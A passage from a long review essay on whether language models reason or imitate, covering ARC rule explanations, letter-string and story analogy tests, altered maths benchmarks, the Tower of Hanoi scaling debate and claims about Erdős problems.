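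These conclusions assume that a model's stated rule reflects how it solved the task. Beger and colleagues checked whether each rule described the grid the model gave, even when the grid was wrong. It did in 92% to 98% of cases, so the models did not usually write rules unrelated to their answers. But a model could find the grid in some other way and then write a rule to fit it. The check also can't distinguish between rules that produce the same grid, as "the middle colour" and "the second smallest number" did for Claude.

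Another reason for caution is that the models' rules often changed between runs. The team ran 48 test cases three times on each model, and a model's rule fell into the same class all three times in 54% to 56% of cases. For o3, the grid was right all three times or wrong all three times in 81% of cases. Either the models solve the same puzzle in different ways from run to run, or their descriptions vary more than their methods do.

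Researchers can go further by testing whether a model can use its rule for something else. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) devised five such tests for each ARC task. The model has to write a program that carries out the rule, judge whether other pairs of grids follow it, invent a new example, repair a faulty one, and work back from an output to a possible input. They tested five models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, on the 400 public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1. The models produced the right grid for 63% to 89% of tasks but passed all five tests for only 21% to 58%. On 50 new handmade tasks, no model passed all five tests for more than 8% of tasks.

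Some of this drop is expected from arithmetic alone, since a solver that passes each of five independent tests 90% of the time passes all five only 59% of the time. Beger, Yi and Mitchell also report that models contradict rules they have coded correctly. When a model's program was right on the task's original examples but the model's response in another test was wrong, the program agreed with that response only 21% of the time. A low figure is expected, because a fully correct program must disagree with a wrong response, so the more important finding is that a model can code a rule correctly and still make such errors.

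Each test also took place in a fresh conversation, so the model could not see its earlier program and had to find the rule again. GPT-5.4 passed all five tests on 185 tasks in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 tasks were in both sets. On 20 tasks that it had passed, running five different tests exposed at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, while running one kind of test five times did so in 20.2%. This suggests that most of the failures come from general unreliability, and that having the model use the rule in different ways adds a few more.

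### ConceptARC-100 and internal representations

ConceptARC has been public since 2023, so newer models may have trained on it. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues released ConceptARC-100 in November 2026 with their paper *ConceptARC at Scale*. It has 100 new tasks for each of the 16 concepts. A program builds each task from a layout, a way of selecting objects and an action such as recolouring or moving them. The team reviewed all 1,600 tasks by hand. Each task has three examples and ten test inputs, so a wrong rule is less likely to pass by luck.

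Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B had the best average, 63.48%. It solved at least one input on 93% of tasks but all ten on only 23.17%. If it either had the right rule for a task and applied it without error or solved none of its inputs, it would solve all ten on about 63% of tasks. If it had an independent 63.48% chance of solving each input, it would solve all ten on about 1%. The actual figure lies between these two, and Qwen may have had partial rules or made errors in applying correct ones. Even a solver with the right rule would get all ten right only 35% of the time if it had a 10% chance of error on each grid.

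Mondorf and colleagues tested only open-weight models, so their results don't show how the leading proprietary models at the top of the ARC table would do.

Because Qwen is an open model, the team could record its activations. They did this just after it had read the third example and averaged the activations over eight sets of examples for the same task. They then measured how often a task's activations were closer to those of another task with the same label than to those of one with a different label. Chance would give 50%. In the layer where grouping by action was strongest, the figure was 73.4% for the action, such as removing or recolouring, and 64.5% for the ConceptARC concept, such as "inside and outside". Tasks with the same action may also look alike, but comparing only visually similar tasks lowered the figure for action by less than two percentage points.

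So Qwen represents something that very different-looking puzzles have in common, which we would not expect from a system that matched only surface appearance. Its activations group the puzzles more by operation than by the concepts that people chose to organise the test. However, the evidence is correlational, because Mondorf and colleagues did not change the activations to see whether the answers changed too. Qwen might not use this information when it solves a task.

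### Does an unhumanlike rule count against reasoning?

Beger and colleagues do not call correct-unintended rules mistakes. Finding a regularity that fits every example and applying it to a new case is a form of inference, even if no one would have chosen it. The models received numbers, which have an order. Nobody has tested whether people given the same tables of digits would use that order too.

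People also settle on unintended rules. Ahn and colleagues gave 75 ARC problems to 260 people and found that many who failed submitted the same wrong grids. On one pattern-completion problem, 54 people gave the right answer on their first attempt, but three shared wrong answers were more common combined. The examples evidently suggested another rule to the people who gave those answers, and it would be odd to conclude that they were not reasoning.

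Gemini's colour-code rule is therefore weak evidence against reasoning, since a reasoner with different habits could easily have produced it. It is much better evidence against the common claim that high ARC scores show humanlike abstraction. The difference matters in practice because someone who relies on a model needs to know how it will extend a rule to new cases.

Some of the other rules are stronger evidence of imitation. On one task, o3 wrote a rule that amounted to a separate case for each example, with no common principle. On another, only two outputs were plausible, and o3's rule chose between them without using the relation that determines which is correct, so it would succeed about half the time. These rules fit the examples but give no reason to expect success on the next grid, so they count as imitation here, even if a person might have written them.

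## Analogy tests with letter strings, stories and distant domains

An ARC task gives the solver several examples of a rule, while a Copycat letter puzzle gives only one example of a change, which the solver has to apply to a different string. Since 2023, researchers have used such puzzles to argue over whether language models can reason by analogy.

Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu of the University of California, Los Angeles, opened the dispute with *Emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2023). They gave letter puzzles to GPT-3 and 57 students. In the simplest puzzles, the new string differs from the example only in its letters, so if abcd becomes abce, ijkl becomes ijkm. Others involve extending a sequence, sorting a jumbled one, removing a repeated letter or correcting a letter that is out of place. Harder versions introduce one to three further differences,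 called generalisations, such as doubled letters, where iijjkkll becomes iijjkkmm. GPT-3 beat the students' average on most types of puzzle. The team concluded that an ability to reason by analogy had emerged in GPT-3 without direct training on such problems.

### A reordered alphabet

Alphabetical sequences are so common in training data that a model could continue i, j, k with l without having learned a more general concept of succession. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, removed the advantage of familiarity by changing the alphabet. This made the puzzles counterfactual tasks, which are familiar tasks with an arbitrary convention changed. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters to new places to make 28 scrambled alphabets, and built other alphabets from symbols. Each prompt included the alphabet above the puzzle.

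An earlier pair of critics, Damian Hodel and Jevin West, had used this alphabet, which later studies adopted. It is easier to read in groups of five letters:

xylkw bfztn jrqah vgmuo pdics e

Suppose an alphabet is reordered so that n comes straight after t, and s straight after c. If bfzt becomes bfzn, what does pdic become? The example replaces the last letter with its successor, so the answer is pdis. A wrong answer can show how the solver reached it. A solver who uses the ordinary alphabet writes pdid. One who writes pdin has taken the rule to be "replace the last letter with n", which fits the example but is less abstract.

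Averaged over all the alphabets, people solved 75.4% of the simplest puzzles, GPT-3 48.8%, GPT-4 45.2% and GPT-3.5 35.0%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models did much worse with the altered ones, especially those made of symbols. GPT-4 could read the new alphabets. When Lewis and Mitchell asked it which letter came next, it was always right, and when they asked which letter came before one that had moved, it was right 97% of the time.

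People were less steady on harder puzzles. With a single generalisation, their accuracy dropped to 35.8%, compared with 27.1% for GPT-4, and with three generalisations both people and models did badly in every alphabet. The evidence that people are more robust than models therefore comes mainly from the simplest puzzles.

### Were the models failing to count?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied to Hodel and West and to an earlier paper in which Lewis and Mitchell had reported the same kind of failure. They argued that the cause had nothing to do with analogy. In their view, a scrambled alphabet forces the solver to convert letters into positions, and language models were known to be bad at counting the items in a list. In positions, the puzzle above is

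6 7 8 9 → 6 7 8 10, so 21 22 23 24 → 21 22 23 25

and the 25th letter is s.

To test this explanation, they gave GPT-4 the ability to write and run code, which it often used to look up the letters' positions without being told to. The relevant letters were neighbours in interval-1 puzzles, as in the example, and two places apart in interval-2 puzzles, where bfzt becomes bfzj and pdic becomes pdie. People clearly outperformed ordinary GPT-4 but did not differ reliably from GPT-4 with code. GPT-4's errors followed a valid but less abstract rule, like the one behind pdin, 46% of the time, compared with 39% for people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data.

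The version with code differed from ordinary GPT-4 in more than its ability to count. It usually wrote a long chain of thought before answering, whereas the researchers told ordinary GPT-4 to give only its answer. The written steps may have helped as much as the code did. The researchers also had to check this version's answers by hand, so they used only 60 puzzles at each interval, and a sample that small could have missed a difference of ten percentage points.

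Lewis and Mitchell reject the premise that the puzzles require counting. One can solve the example by finding c in the printed list and reading off the next letter, without knowing that c is the 24th. They are right about that puzzle, and GPT-4 could find the next letter when asked. But the solver also has to notice that n follows t, decide that this is the relevant relation and apply it to a new string. Ordinary GPT-4 had to do all of this before writing anything down. It may have failed because it couldn't write out intermediate steps, rather than because it couldn't count or see the relation.

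They also object that converting letters to numbers violates the spirit of these puzzles, since Hofstadter and Mitchell designed them so that arithmetic would play no role. This is a good objection to claims that models make analogies as people do. It matters less for telling reasoning from imitation, because a procedure that uses positions works with any alphabet.

Lewis and Mitchell have a stronger piece of evidence in a number puzzle from the original 2023 study, where counting is a less plausible excuse. The solver has to complete a grid such as this one:

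| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | ? |

In the original puzzles, the blank was always in the bottom right corner. When Lewis and Mitchell put it in random places, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 47.7%, while people scored 71.5% on the original puzzles and 77.1% on the altered ones. GPT-4 could still identify where the blank was, and replacing the digits with symbols hardly affected its score. It may have done better on the original puzzles because the last position is also where the text would naturally continue, and GPT-4 was trained to predict continuations. Whatever the reason, a system that grasped the general pattern in the rows and columns should not do so much worse when a different cell is missing.

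### The same alphabet in 2026

Even among models of the GPT-4 generation, results varied. According to the review *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), Claude 3 matched people on one analogy task that Musker and colleagues devised, while GPT-4 and Llama-405B did not. Reasoning models have since changed the picture much more. In November 2026, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, returned to Hodel and West's alphabet and the six kinds of change that Webb and colleagues had used. They gave each model configuration 1,200 puzzles, 600 at each interval, with these results:

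| Model | Interval 1 | Interval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.17% | 97.33% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.50% | 85.33% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.67% | 76.00% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.33% | 62.67% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.67% | 29.50% |

GPT-5.4 made five errors in 600 puzzles at interval 1. Four of the five models beat the 51.5% average for people at interval 2, which Long and colleagues quote from earlier work by Webb's group. The failure that Lewis and Mitchell found is therefore not a general limit of language models, though GLM-5.3 still shows something like it. More reasoning also helps. At low effort, GPT-5.4 scored only 89.33% at interval 1.

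Most of the models had particular trouble with puzzles that require repairing an out-of-place letter. At interval 2, Kimi-K3 solved 48% of these, GLM-5.3 7% and Qwen3.8-27B 3%. GPT-4 with code had also done worse on repairing and sorting than on the other changes. Some of these errors may be less serious than they look, because Long and colleagues counted only the exact intended answer as right and gave no credit for answers that followed a more literal but valid rule.

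The results are weaker evidence about unfamiliar alphabets than they would have been in 2023. All 1,200 puzzles use one alphabet, which has been public since then, along with code for generating the puzzles. Newer models may have trained on it. Recall seems unlikely to explain GPT-5.4's near-perfect score across six kinds of change, but a few freshly scrambled alphabets would have been a better test. Long and colleagues also left out symbol alphabets, puzzles with generalisations and grids with a moved blank.

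The scores also don't show how GPT-5.4 solved the puzzles. It could have read off neighbouring letters, as Lewis and Mitchell recommend, or converted each letter to its position in the alphabet. Either method would work on new alphabets.

### Stories with the same plot

Story tests usually require only recognising an analogy, rather than completing one as in the letter puzzles. The 2023 study used 18 problems by Dedre Gentner and colleagues, each with a source story and two candidate stories. Both candidates have the same characters and similar events, but only one has the causal structure of the source.

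In one problem, a mule called Julius sees some pears, suspects that they are rotten and wants to find out. He can't reach them and is disappointed. In the first candidate analogy, Cindy suspects that some records are bad and wants to buy them to see whether she is right, but she can't afford them. In the second, Cindy wants the records, can't afford them, and then decides that they are probably boring. The first is the better analogy because Julius's doubt makes him curious, whereas Cindy's doubt in the second comes after her disappointment and seems to be a way of consoling herself.

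Lewis and Mitchell gave GPT-4 every problem twice, once with the candidate stories in each order. GPT-4 got all 18 right when the correct story came first and 13 right when it came second. People scored 78% in both orders. If order made no difference, the chance of all five errors falling on the second order would be 1 in 32, and the data from 2023 showed a bias in the same direction. GPT-4's overall accuracy was 86%, higher than people's, so the effect of order would not have been visible from the average score alone.

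The correct candidates also tended to follow the source story sentence by sentence, so matching similar sentences could serve as a shortcut. For example, "They seem to be rotten" in one story matched "these look really bad" in the other. When Lewis and Mitchell rewrote the correct stories to remove these parallels, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86% to 72% and people's from 78% to 70%. People evidently benefited from the parallels too. GPT-4's accuracy fell more, but with 18 problems the difference could be due to chance.

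*Enhancing Structural Mapping with LLM-derived Abstractions for Analogical Reasoning in Narratives* (Khojasteh, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sets surface similarity against structure more directly, in a larger test of 1,096 story problems built around proverbs. The model has to choose which of two candidate stories has the same plot structure as a source story. In one problem, the source and the wrong candidate are both about trouble at work, but one ends in a reward and the other in rejection. The right candidate is about a breakup. Qwen3-8B, writing out its reasoning, chose correctly 79% of the time when the right story resembled the source on the surface and 42% when it did not. Llama-3.1-8B scored 75% and 41%. Guessing would give 50%.

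A score below chance means that something makes the model favour the wrong answer. Khojasteh and colleagues also built a program that pairs events by how similar their descriptions are, without looking for deeper roles. Its scores indicate roughly what surface matching alone achieves. Using events extracted by Qwen, the program scored 67% on near analogies and 24% on distant ones. Qwen itself scored higher on both, so it was not merely matching surfaces. When the program first relabelled events in more general terms, such as "struggle" for an excessive workload, its accuracy on distant analogies rose to as much as 47%.

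Both language models in this experiment are small, with about eight billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The results show that surface similarity can mislead a model that handles easier analogies well, but they are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

### From melting ice to coloured grids

The 200 tasks in *ARCANA*, from October 2026, require more distant analogies. They look like ARC tasks, but their rules come from objects and events in the world. In one, teal cells stand for ice, red cells for hot water and blue cells for cold water. The ice melts only where hot water touches it, and the number of blue cells afterwards equals the combined number of teal and red cells that produced them. The solver sees only coloured grids and has to think of melting or find the rule without it.

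The human results come from 80 undergraduates, who had one attempt at each task they received and also described the analogy they saw. They got 58.35% of the grids exactly right, or 68.96% when counting grids with errors in a cell or two that don't affect the rule. For 93.5% of the tasks, at least two people got the grid exactly right.

Each model had up to twelve attempts per task, six with text alone and six with images and a prompt to look for an analogy. A task counted as solved if any attempt was exactly right. GPT-5.2 scored 48.33%, Gemini 3 Pro 29.19%, Grok 4.1 Fast 18.66% and Claude Opus 4.5 7.18%. People did better even though they had only one attempt per task. However, the models ran at their default reasoning effort, which may have lowered some scores. They also date from late 2025, and scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose steeply in the following year, so the gap between people and models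 on ARCANA may have narrowed or closed.

Identifying the analogy seems to help solve the task. Among people, correct analogies correlated moderately with correct grids (0.39). On tasks about pulleys, Gemini always identified the analogy and solved 67%, while GPT-5.2 never identified it and solved none. This pattern is suggestive, but working out the rule may also make it easier to name afterwards.

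A solver can also produce a correct grid without drawing a distant analogy. One task represents Kepler's second law, by which the line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, and marks the area with purple cells. Only one of six participants solved it, but a solver could do so without thinking of planets, by noticing that the number of purple cells stays the same. *ARCANA* acknowledges this. For such tasks, the solver's description is better evidence of analogy than the grid, though stated rules carry the same uncertainty as in ARC.

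### Inventing an analogy

Recognising or completing an analogy is easier to score than inventing one, because somebody has already chosen the two situations and usually has an answer in mind. Some completions can still be better than others. Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, compared six models with people on word analogies such as "diary is to person as crown is to what?" Raters rated the similarity of the two relations from 1 to 7. "Monarch", which only models gave, scored 4.00, and "king", the best human answer, scored 3.50.

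Five of the six models had higher average ratings than people, by up to 0.18 points. This advantage disappeared when Liu and colleagues compared only the most common answer from each group, which made up 85% of the models' responses and 64% of people's. So the models had higher averages because they gave fewer weak answers. However, of the 1,869 rated completions that only models produced, 217 scored higher than the best human answer.

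An invented analogy can fail because it is already familiar, as when an atom is compared to the solar system, or because it may explain nothing, as when a teapot is compared to the French Revolution. A single creativity score can't distinguish these failures. Dinu, Florescu and Resceanu (2025), in *A Comparative Approach to Assessing Linguistic Creativity of Large Language Models*, found that 24 models outperformed 24 people on tasks that involved making new words and metaphors. An automatic tool scored the answers for originality, elaboration and flexibility. None of these measures whether a metaphor fits, so a striking metaphor that makes no sense could still score well.

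Schapiro, Jagadish and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans*, separate the two qualities. Their test, KOMBINE, which a 2026 revision extended to models as recent as GPT-6 Astra, starts from two unrelated things chosen at random. Given a blue whale and a mattress, one model produced these chains:

- whale: covered by epidermis, which hosts barnacles, which feed on plankton
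- mattress: covered by ticking, which hosts dust mites, which feed on skin flakes

It then carried the vacuum cleaner over from the mattress to the whale and invented a drone that grooms whales by removing barnacles.

The analogy counts as valid only if every statement is true and the relations match at each step. Surprise is a separate score:

surprise = (d₀ + d₁ + … + dₙ) / (n + 1)

Here d₀ is the distance in meaning between the two starting items, and the other terms are the distances between the items at each later step, such as barnacles and dust mites. A program estimates these distances from how words occur in text. Originality is the distance between a response and the most similar responses from others. Invalid analogies score zero on every measure, so strangeness alone doesn't earn points.

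Gentner's theory suggests stricter requirements for soundness. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (Donvito and Lieto, 2026) turns the theory's principles into criteria for grading programs, which also work for a single analogy. The whale analogy meets them because its items and relations pair off one to one in a connected chain and the drone is a new inference, though this doesn't show that the drone would be useful.

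On average, the 35 models in KOMBINE produced a valid analogy 53.4% of the time, compared with 32.9% for the 75 human participants. The participants were online workers, not scientists or writers, and their skipped items counted as zero. Other language models did most of the judging, and people agreed with unanimous verdicts from a panel of three models only 75% of the time. The result is good evidence that models can invent sound analogies between arbitrary things, but the size of their lead over people is uncertain.

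Soundness seems to be harder to judge than novelty. *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning* (2026) had people compare pairs of analogies for scientific problems. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.45 on how distant the two domains were, 0.33 on novelty and −0.13, slightly below chance, on which analogy had the deeper structure. KOMBINE's narrower questions, such as whether two relations are the same, may be easier to answer than a general question about depth.

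The largest of these studies with blind human ratings is Dong and Yakura's *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), in which 644 people wrote metaphors for experiences such as sitting through a boring class. Some worked alone, while others could use or adapt five suggestions from GPT-4o. Then 351 raters scored the metaphors from 0 to 100 without knowing whether a model had been involved.

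Among native English speakers, the suggestions raised the combined score for novelty and surprise by 4.8 points and the score for aptness and explanation by 3.1. Non-native speakers gained 3.7 points on aptness and explanation but showed no reliable gain in novelty. The gains in novelty were largest for the weakest metaphors, much as the models' advantage in word analogies came from avoiding poor answers. These ratings don't isolate the model's ability, because a person chose which suggestions to use.

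Dong and Yakura also had three models write metaphors on their own, told to adopt the backgrounds of the human writers. They measured how varied these metaphors were but did not have people rate them. Each model's metaphors were more alike than those of any human group, including the group that had used GPT-4o's suggestions. Raising the randomness of the models' output made it more varied, but the variety levelled off below that of the human groups. Only one setting exceeded that plateau, and about one word in seven of its output was gibberish.

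## Altered problems, harder problems and unsolved problems

Researchers have made recall less useful to models in three ways. They have changed a name, a number or an answer option in school arithmetic and exam questions, enlarged puzzles until the solution takes hundreds or thousands of moves, and given models problems that nobody had solved. But a model can fail an altered or enlarged problem for reasons that have little to do with reasoning, and a problem that looks unsolved may be easy or may have a forgotten solution.

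### New numbers in old problems

GSM8K is a public collection of more than 8,000 grade-school mathematics questions that require only the four basic operations. It is so popular that its questions may well have entered training data. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of these questions into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template in 50 ways, keeping the numbers close to the original range, and gave the resulting 5,000 questions to 25 models. Most were open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, but the 25 also included OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview.

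Changing the names in the questions lowered scores only a little, and changing the numbers lowered them more. Of the 25 models, 21 did better on the original 100 questions than on a typical set of variants. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected contamination, and hypothesised that the models replicate reasoning steps from their training data.

Scores also varied between the 50 sets of variants. For Google's Gemma2-9B, the best and worst sets differed by more than 12 percentage points, and for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini by about 15. Mirzadeh and colleagues treat this as a sign of fragile reasoning, but chance could produce it too. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each of 100 questions, the standard deviation of its score is

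√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04

or 4 percentage points. The best and worst of 50 such scores will typically differ by about 18 points. The real figure should be somewhat smaller, because a model solves some templates almost every time, but a gap of 12 or 15 points is unsurprising for a model that simply slips now and then.

The drop from the original questions to the variants is better evidence, because chance is no more likely to favour the originals than the variants. But the 21 models' results are not independent, because all the models answered the same 100 originals, which may have been slightly easier than the variants. The drop was negligible for GPT-4o, so the evidence for recall came mostly from smaller models.

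Adding irrelevant information lowered scores much more. Suppose a bakery sells 40 loaves in the morning and 25 in the afternoon, and ten of the afternoon loaves are slightly burnt. Asked how many loaves it sold, a solver who expects every number in a school problem to have a use may subtract the ten burnt ones, although they were sold too. When Mirzadeh and colleagues added clauses of this kind, scores fell by up to 65%, and even the best models of 2024 did worse. The models still struggled after seeing worked examples with similar irrelevant clauses, which should have taught them to expect useless numbers. This weakens the defence that they were misled because school problems rarely contain such numbers.

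### How large a drop has to be

People slip on altered problems as well, so a drop needs something to compare it with. Let *a* be a model's score on the original problems and *b* its score on the altered ones. Suppose some of its original successes came from recall or a shortcut that the alteration defeats, and the rest came from a method that works equally well on both versions. Then

share of successes that depended on recall or a shortcut = 1 − b/a

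If the alteration also makes the problems harder, people's scores allow a rough correction. If people keep a fraction *h* of their original score, the share becomes

1 − (b/a)/h

For example, a model that falls from 90% to 72% keeps 80% of its score, which suggests a share of 20%. But if people fall from 90% to 81% on the same problems, they keep 90% of their score, and the model's share falls to about 11%. For GPT-4 on Lewis and Mitchell's rewritten stories, the corrected share is about 7%, which is far too small to establish with 18 stories.

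So the size of a drop in score is not diagnostic by itself. Even a twenty-point drop may mean nothing if people's scores fall by as much, whereas a five-point drop may be meaningful if people's scores don't fall at all and the test has thousands of items. The pattern of errors can be more informative.

### How many sisters does Alice's brother have?

Alice has N brothers and M sisters. How many sisters does Alice's brother have? The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) used this "Alice in Wonderland" problem with four pairs of numbers, none above seven, so no version is harder than another. They ran every version at least 30 times on each model with each of three kinds of prompt. One prompt specified only the format of the answer, one encouraged careful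 thinking, and one allowed only the final number.

GPT-4 was almost always wrong with one pair of numbers and almost always right with another, and this happened with all three prompts. Chance can't explain the difference, because the GPT-4 experiment had 60 trials per version. If GPT-4 had a steady 50% success rate, its score on a version would seldom fall outside 37% to 63%.

Nezhurina and colleagues also checked whether the models lacked some basic skill. They kept the first sentence of the problem but asked how many brothers Alice's sister has (N), how many siblings Alice has (N + M) or how many girls there are in total (M + 1). Models could answer these questions whatever the numbers were. The last question has the same answer as the original problem, so the models could evidently count Alice among the girls when the question made it obvious that they should.

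This is much better evidence than a modest fall in an average score. A careless person would forget to count Alice about as often with three sisters as with four. If changing the numbers changes whether a model counts her, the model isn't applying one general method to all the versions. It might have several methods, one of them right, and choose between them based on irrelevant details.

Reasoning models such as o1-mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored higher on average than ordinary models, but their scores still fluctuated strongly. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results don't show whether the best models of late 2026 still fluctuate this way. A new model's perfect score on the published versions wouldn't rule it out, because Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, went from zero to strong performance across the variations after Nezhurina and colleagues trained it on examples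 of the problem.

### When the right answer is missing

*On the Limits of LLM Reasoning* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2026) replaced the correct option in multiple-choice exams with "None of the other answers", which then became the correct choice. The accuracy of the 16 models tested fell by between 10% and 93%, and several large, widely used models did worse than guessing. Models trained specifically for reasoning lost much less accuracy than others, but a model's size was a poor predictor of its loss.

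Sánchez Salido and colleagues describe the alteration as blocking recall, but it doesn't fully block recall on questions of fact. Suppose the question asks for the capital of Australia and the options are Sydney, Melbourne, Perth and "None of the other answers". Anyone who remembers Canberra can reject the three cities. The alteration removes the chance to recognise the right answer among the options, or to pick whichever option seems most likely.

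Picking the likeliest option is a sensible strategy for someone with partial knowledge. A student who vaguely thinks that Canberra sounds better than Sydney gets the original question right, but gets the altered one wrong if Sydney then sounds best. The same habit explains how a model can score below chance, because it picks the most plausible remaining option, which is always wrong, instead of guessing at random. A large drop therefore shows that a model ranks the options without testing each one, not that it had memorised the exam.

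Comparing two sets of questions gives more direct evidence about memorisation. One set was MMLU, a public benchmark that developers have used for years, and the other was private. Models did slightly better on the private questions before the alteration, so those were not harder. But the alteration reduced performance more on the public questions, as one would expect if models had learned to associate some of them with their answers.

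### Towers of up to fifteen disks

Making a problem larger is another way to get beyond memorised solutions. Farajtabar and colleagues used puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking* because mathematics tests had given an ambiguous result. Reasoning models had a bigger lead over ordinary models on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American school competition, than on the 2024 edition. The newer problems might need more reasoning, or the ordinary models might have memorised more of the older ones. People scored higher in 2025 than in 2024, while the models scored lower, which points towards memorisation.

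They chose four puzzles whose size depends on a single number:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one.
- In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a line have to change places.
- In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another's agent unless their own agent is there.
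- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks.

Farajtabar and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model. Each model had 25 attempts at every size and could write up to 64,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and produces. A program checked every move.

On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and wrote less. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, both kinds solved none. As the puzzles neared the size at which the reasoning models failed, these models began to write less before answering, although they were well below the length limit. Telling them the procedure for the Tower of Hanoi helped little, and they still failed at about the same size.

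The Tower of Hanoi makes it easy to work out how much of this could come from length alone. To move n disks, one has to move the top n − 1 out of the way, move the largest disk, and then move the n − 1 back on top of it. If M(n) is the smallest number of moves, then

M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1

so ten disks need 1,023 moves and fifteen need 32,767. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, estimate that writing down a move takes about eight tokens. The table adds the chance of a perfect solution for a solver who knows the method but makes occasional slips.

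| Disks | Moves | Tokens | No errors, if each move is 99.9% reliable | No errors, if each move is 99.99% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,040 | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 8,184 | 36% | 90% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 65,528 | 0.03% | 44% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 262,136 | practically 0% | 4% |

At thirteen disks, the list of moves no longer fits within 64,000 tokens, so even a model with a perfect grasp of the puzzle would run out of space and score zero.

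That objection is correct for the tallest towers but doesn't explain the collapse, which the revised version of *The Illusion of Thinking* puts at seven or eight disks. The solution for eight disks takes only about 2,000 tokens, plus whatever the model writes while working it out.

Accumulated slips are a better explanation. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so it roughly squares the chance of getting them all right. A model with a 90% chance at one size would have an 81% chance at the next, followed by 66%, 43%, 19% and 3%. On a graph this looks like a sudden collapse, even though the model chooses each move as reliably as before. This explanation also fits the finding that knowing the procedure doesn't help, since the difficulty is in carrying it out.

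### Impossible crossings and borrowed programs

Slips don't explain every failure. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that models could make more than 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but struggled with planning puzzles that have much shorter solutions. A simple rule gives the next move in the Tower of Hanoi, while in River Crossing or Blocks World the solver may have to try several possibilities and abandon some. The length of a solution is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, and failures on short puzzles that require search are more worrying than failures on Tower of Hanoi puzzles with many disks.

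Khan and colleagues note that earlier critics had found some of the River Crossing puzzles impossible to solve. If the boat holds three people, at most five pairs can get across, so a score of zero on six pairs is not evidence that the model reasons poorly.

Khan and colleagues ran their own small test of OpenAI's o4-mini, without letting it run code. It failed to solve the puzzle with five pairs and a boat for three, though a solution exists, and in some conversations it called the puzzle "logically impossible". Khan and colleagues blame the text-only format, which forces a model to keep track of everything in writing. The format surely makes the task harder, but it doesn't force a model to call a solvable puzzle impossible.

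With access to Python, o4-mini solved a puzzle with twenty pairs and a boat for four. Its first plan was wrong, but it simulated the plan, found the error and switched to another. GPT-4o, an ordinary model with the same access, wrote a program for a faulty plan and submitted the result. These examples come from a few recorded conversations, so they don't show how often each outcome occurs.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* reports preliminary trials in which several models were asked for a program that prints the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with fifteen disks. They wrote it with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, which shows that the 32,767 moves are not an obstacle for a model that can leave them to a program. This is weak evidence of reasoning, though, because the program is a few lines long and appears in many programming textbooks. A model can therefore recall it, and the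 large puzzles were supposed to exclude recall.

In the July 2026 essay in Quanta Magazine, Bubeck said that OpenAI's models from GPT-5.5 onwards no longer have the problem and that it would be interesting to revisit the Apple results, but he gave no scores. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google whose laboratory had found something similar to the Apple team, wants AI systems to apply an algorithm reliably whether or not anyone calls that reasoning. Most of the objections don't weaken his point. The experiment was good evidence that the reasoning models of early 2025 could not carry out long procedures dependably on their own, but not that they couldn't reason, because a person who had to write out 1,023 moves without a mistake might well fail too.

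### Proofs that nobody had written

An unsolved problem has no known proof for a model to recite. Mathematics also has an unusual advantage as a test, because a proof can be checked without knowing anything about its author. Specialists can go through it line by line, or someone can write it in the language of Lean. This program accepts a proof only if every step follows from the previous ones by fixed rules, so fluent writing doesn't help a bad argument pass.

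The main risk with using an unsolved problem is that it wasn't really open. In October 2025, according to Live in the Future (2026), an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems of Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who maintains the website listing these problems, pointed out that GPT-5 had only found solutions already in the literature. According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, much of AI's help with Erdős problems in the following months was also literature search. Other problems were open only because hardly anyone had tried them. The Decoder reports that several of the solutions from early 2026 were at the level of challenging homework.

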